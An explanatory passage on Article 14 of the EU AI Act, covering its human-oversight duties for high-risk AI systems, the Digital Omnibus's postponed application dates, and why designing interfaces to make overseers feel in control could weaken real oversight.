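
Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor it for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and to stop the system. Passi and Singh set out similar conditions for overseeing AI agents. Overseers must know enough about the system, see enough of what it does, have meaningful control over it and be able to intervene in time.

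These duties do not apply yet. The Act originally set a date of 2 August 2026 for systems considered high-risk because of their use, such as screening job applicants, and 2 August 2027 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Even once the duties apply, an agent that repairs billing software would probably not count as high-risk.

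Article 14 does not require overseers to feel in control. The only state of mind it mentions is closer to doubt, since overseers must be able to remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a system's output. An interface that raised felt agency without adding control might make that awareness harder to maintain. A provider could use seeded errors, but not a high agency rating, to show that overseers can detect anomalies, although the article sets no minimum detection rate.

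Designing oversight to make people feel in control could conflict with the law. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 generally requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. In the experiments by Beyer and colleagues, people felt less agency over an outcome when someone else could also have acted. A designer who wanted each checker to feel as much in control as possible might therefore remove the second checker.
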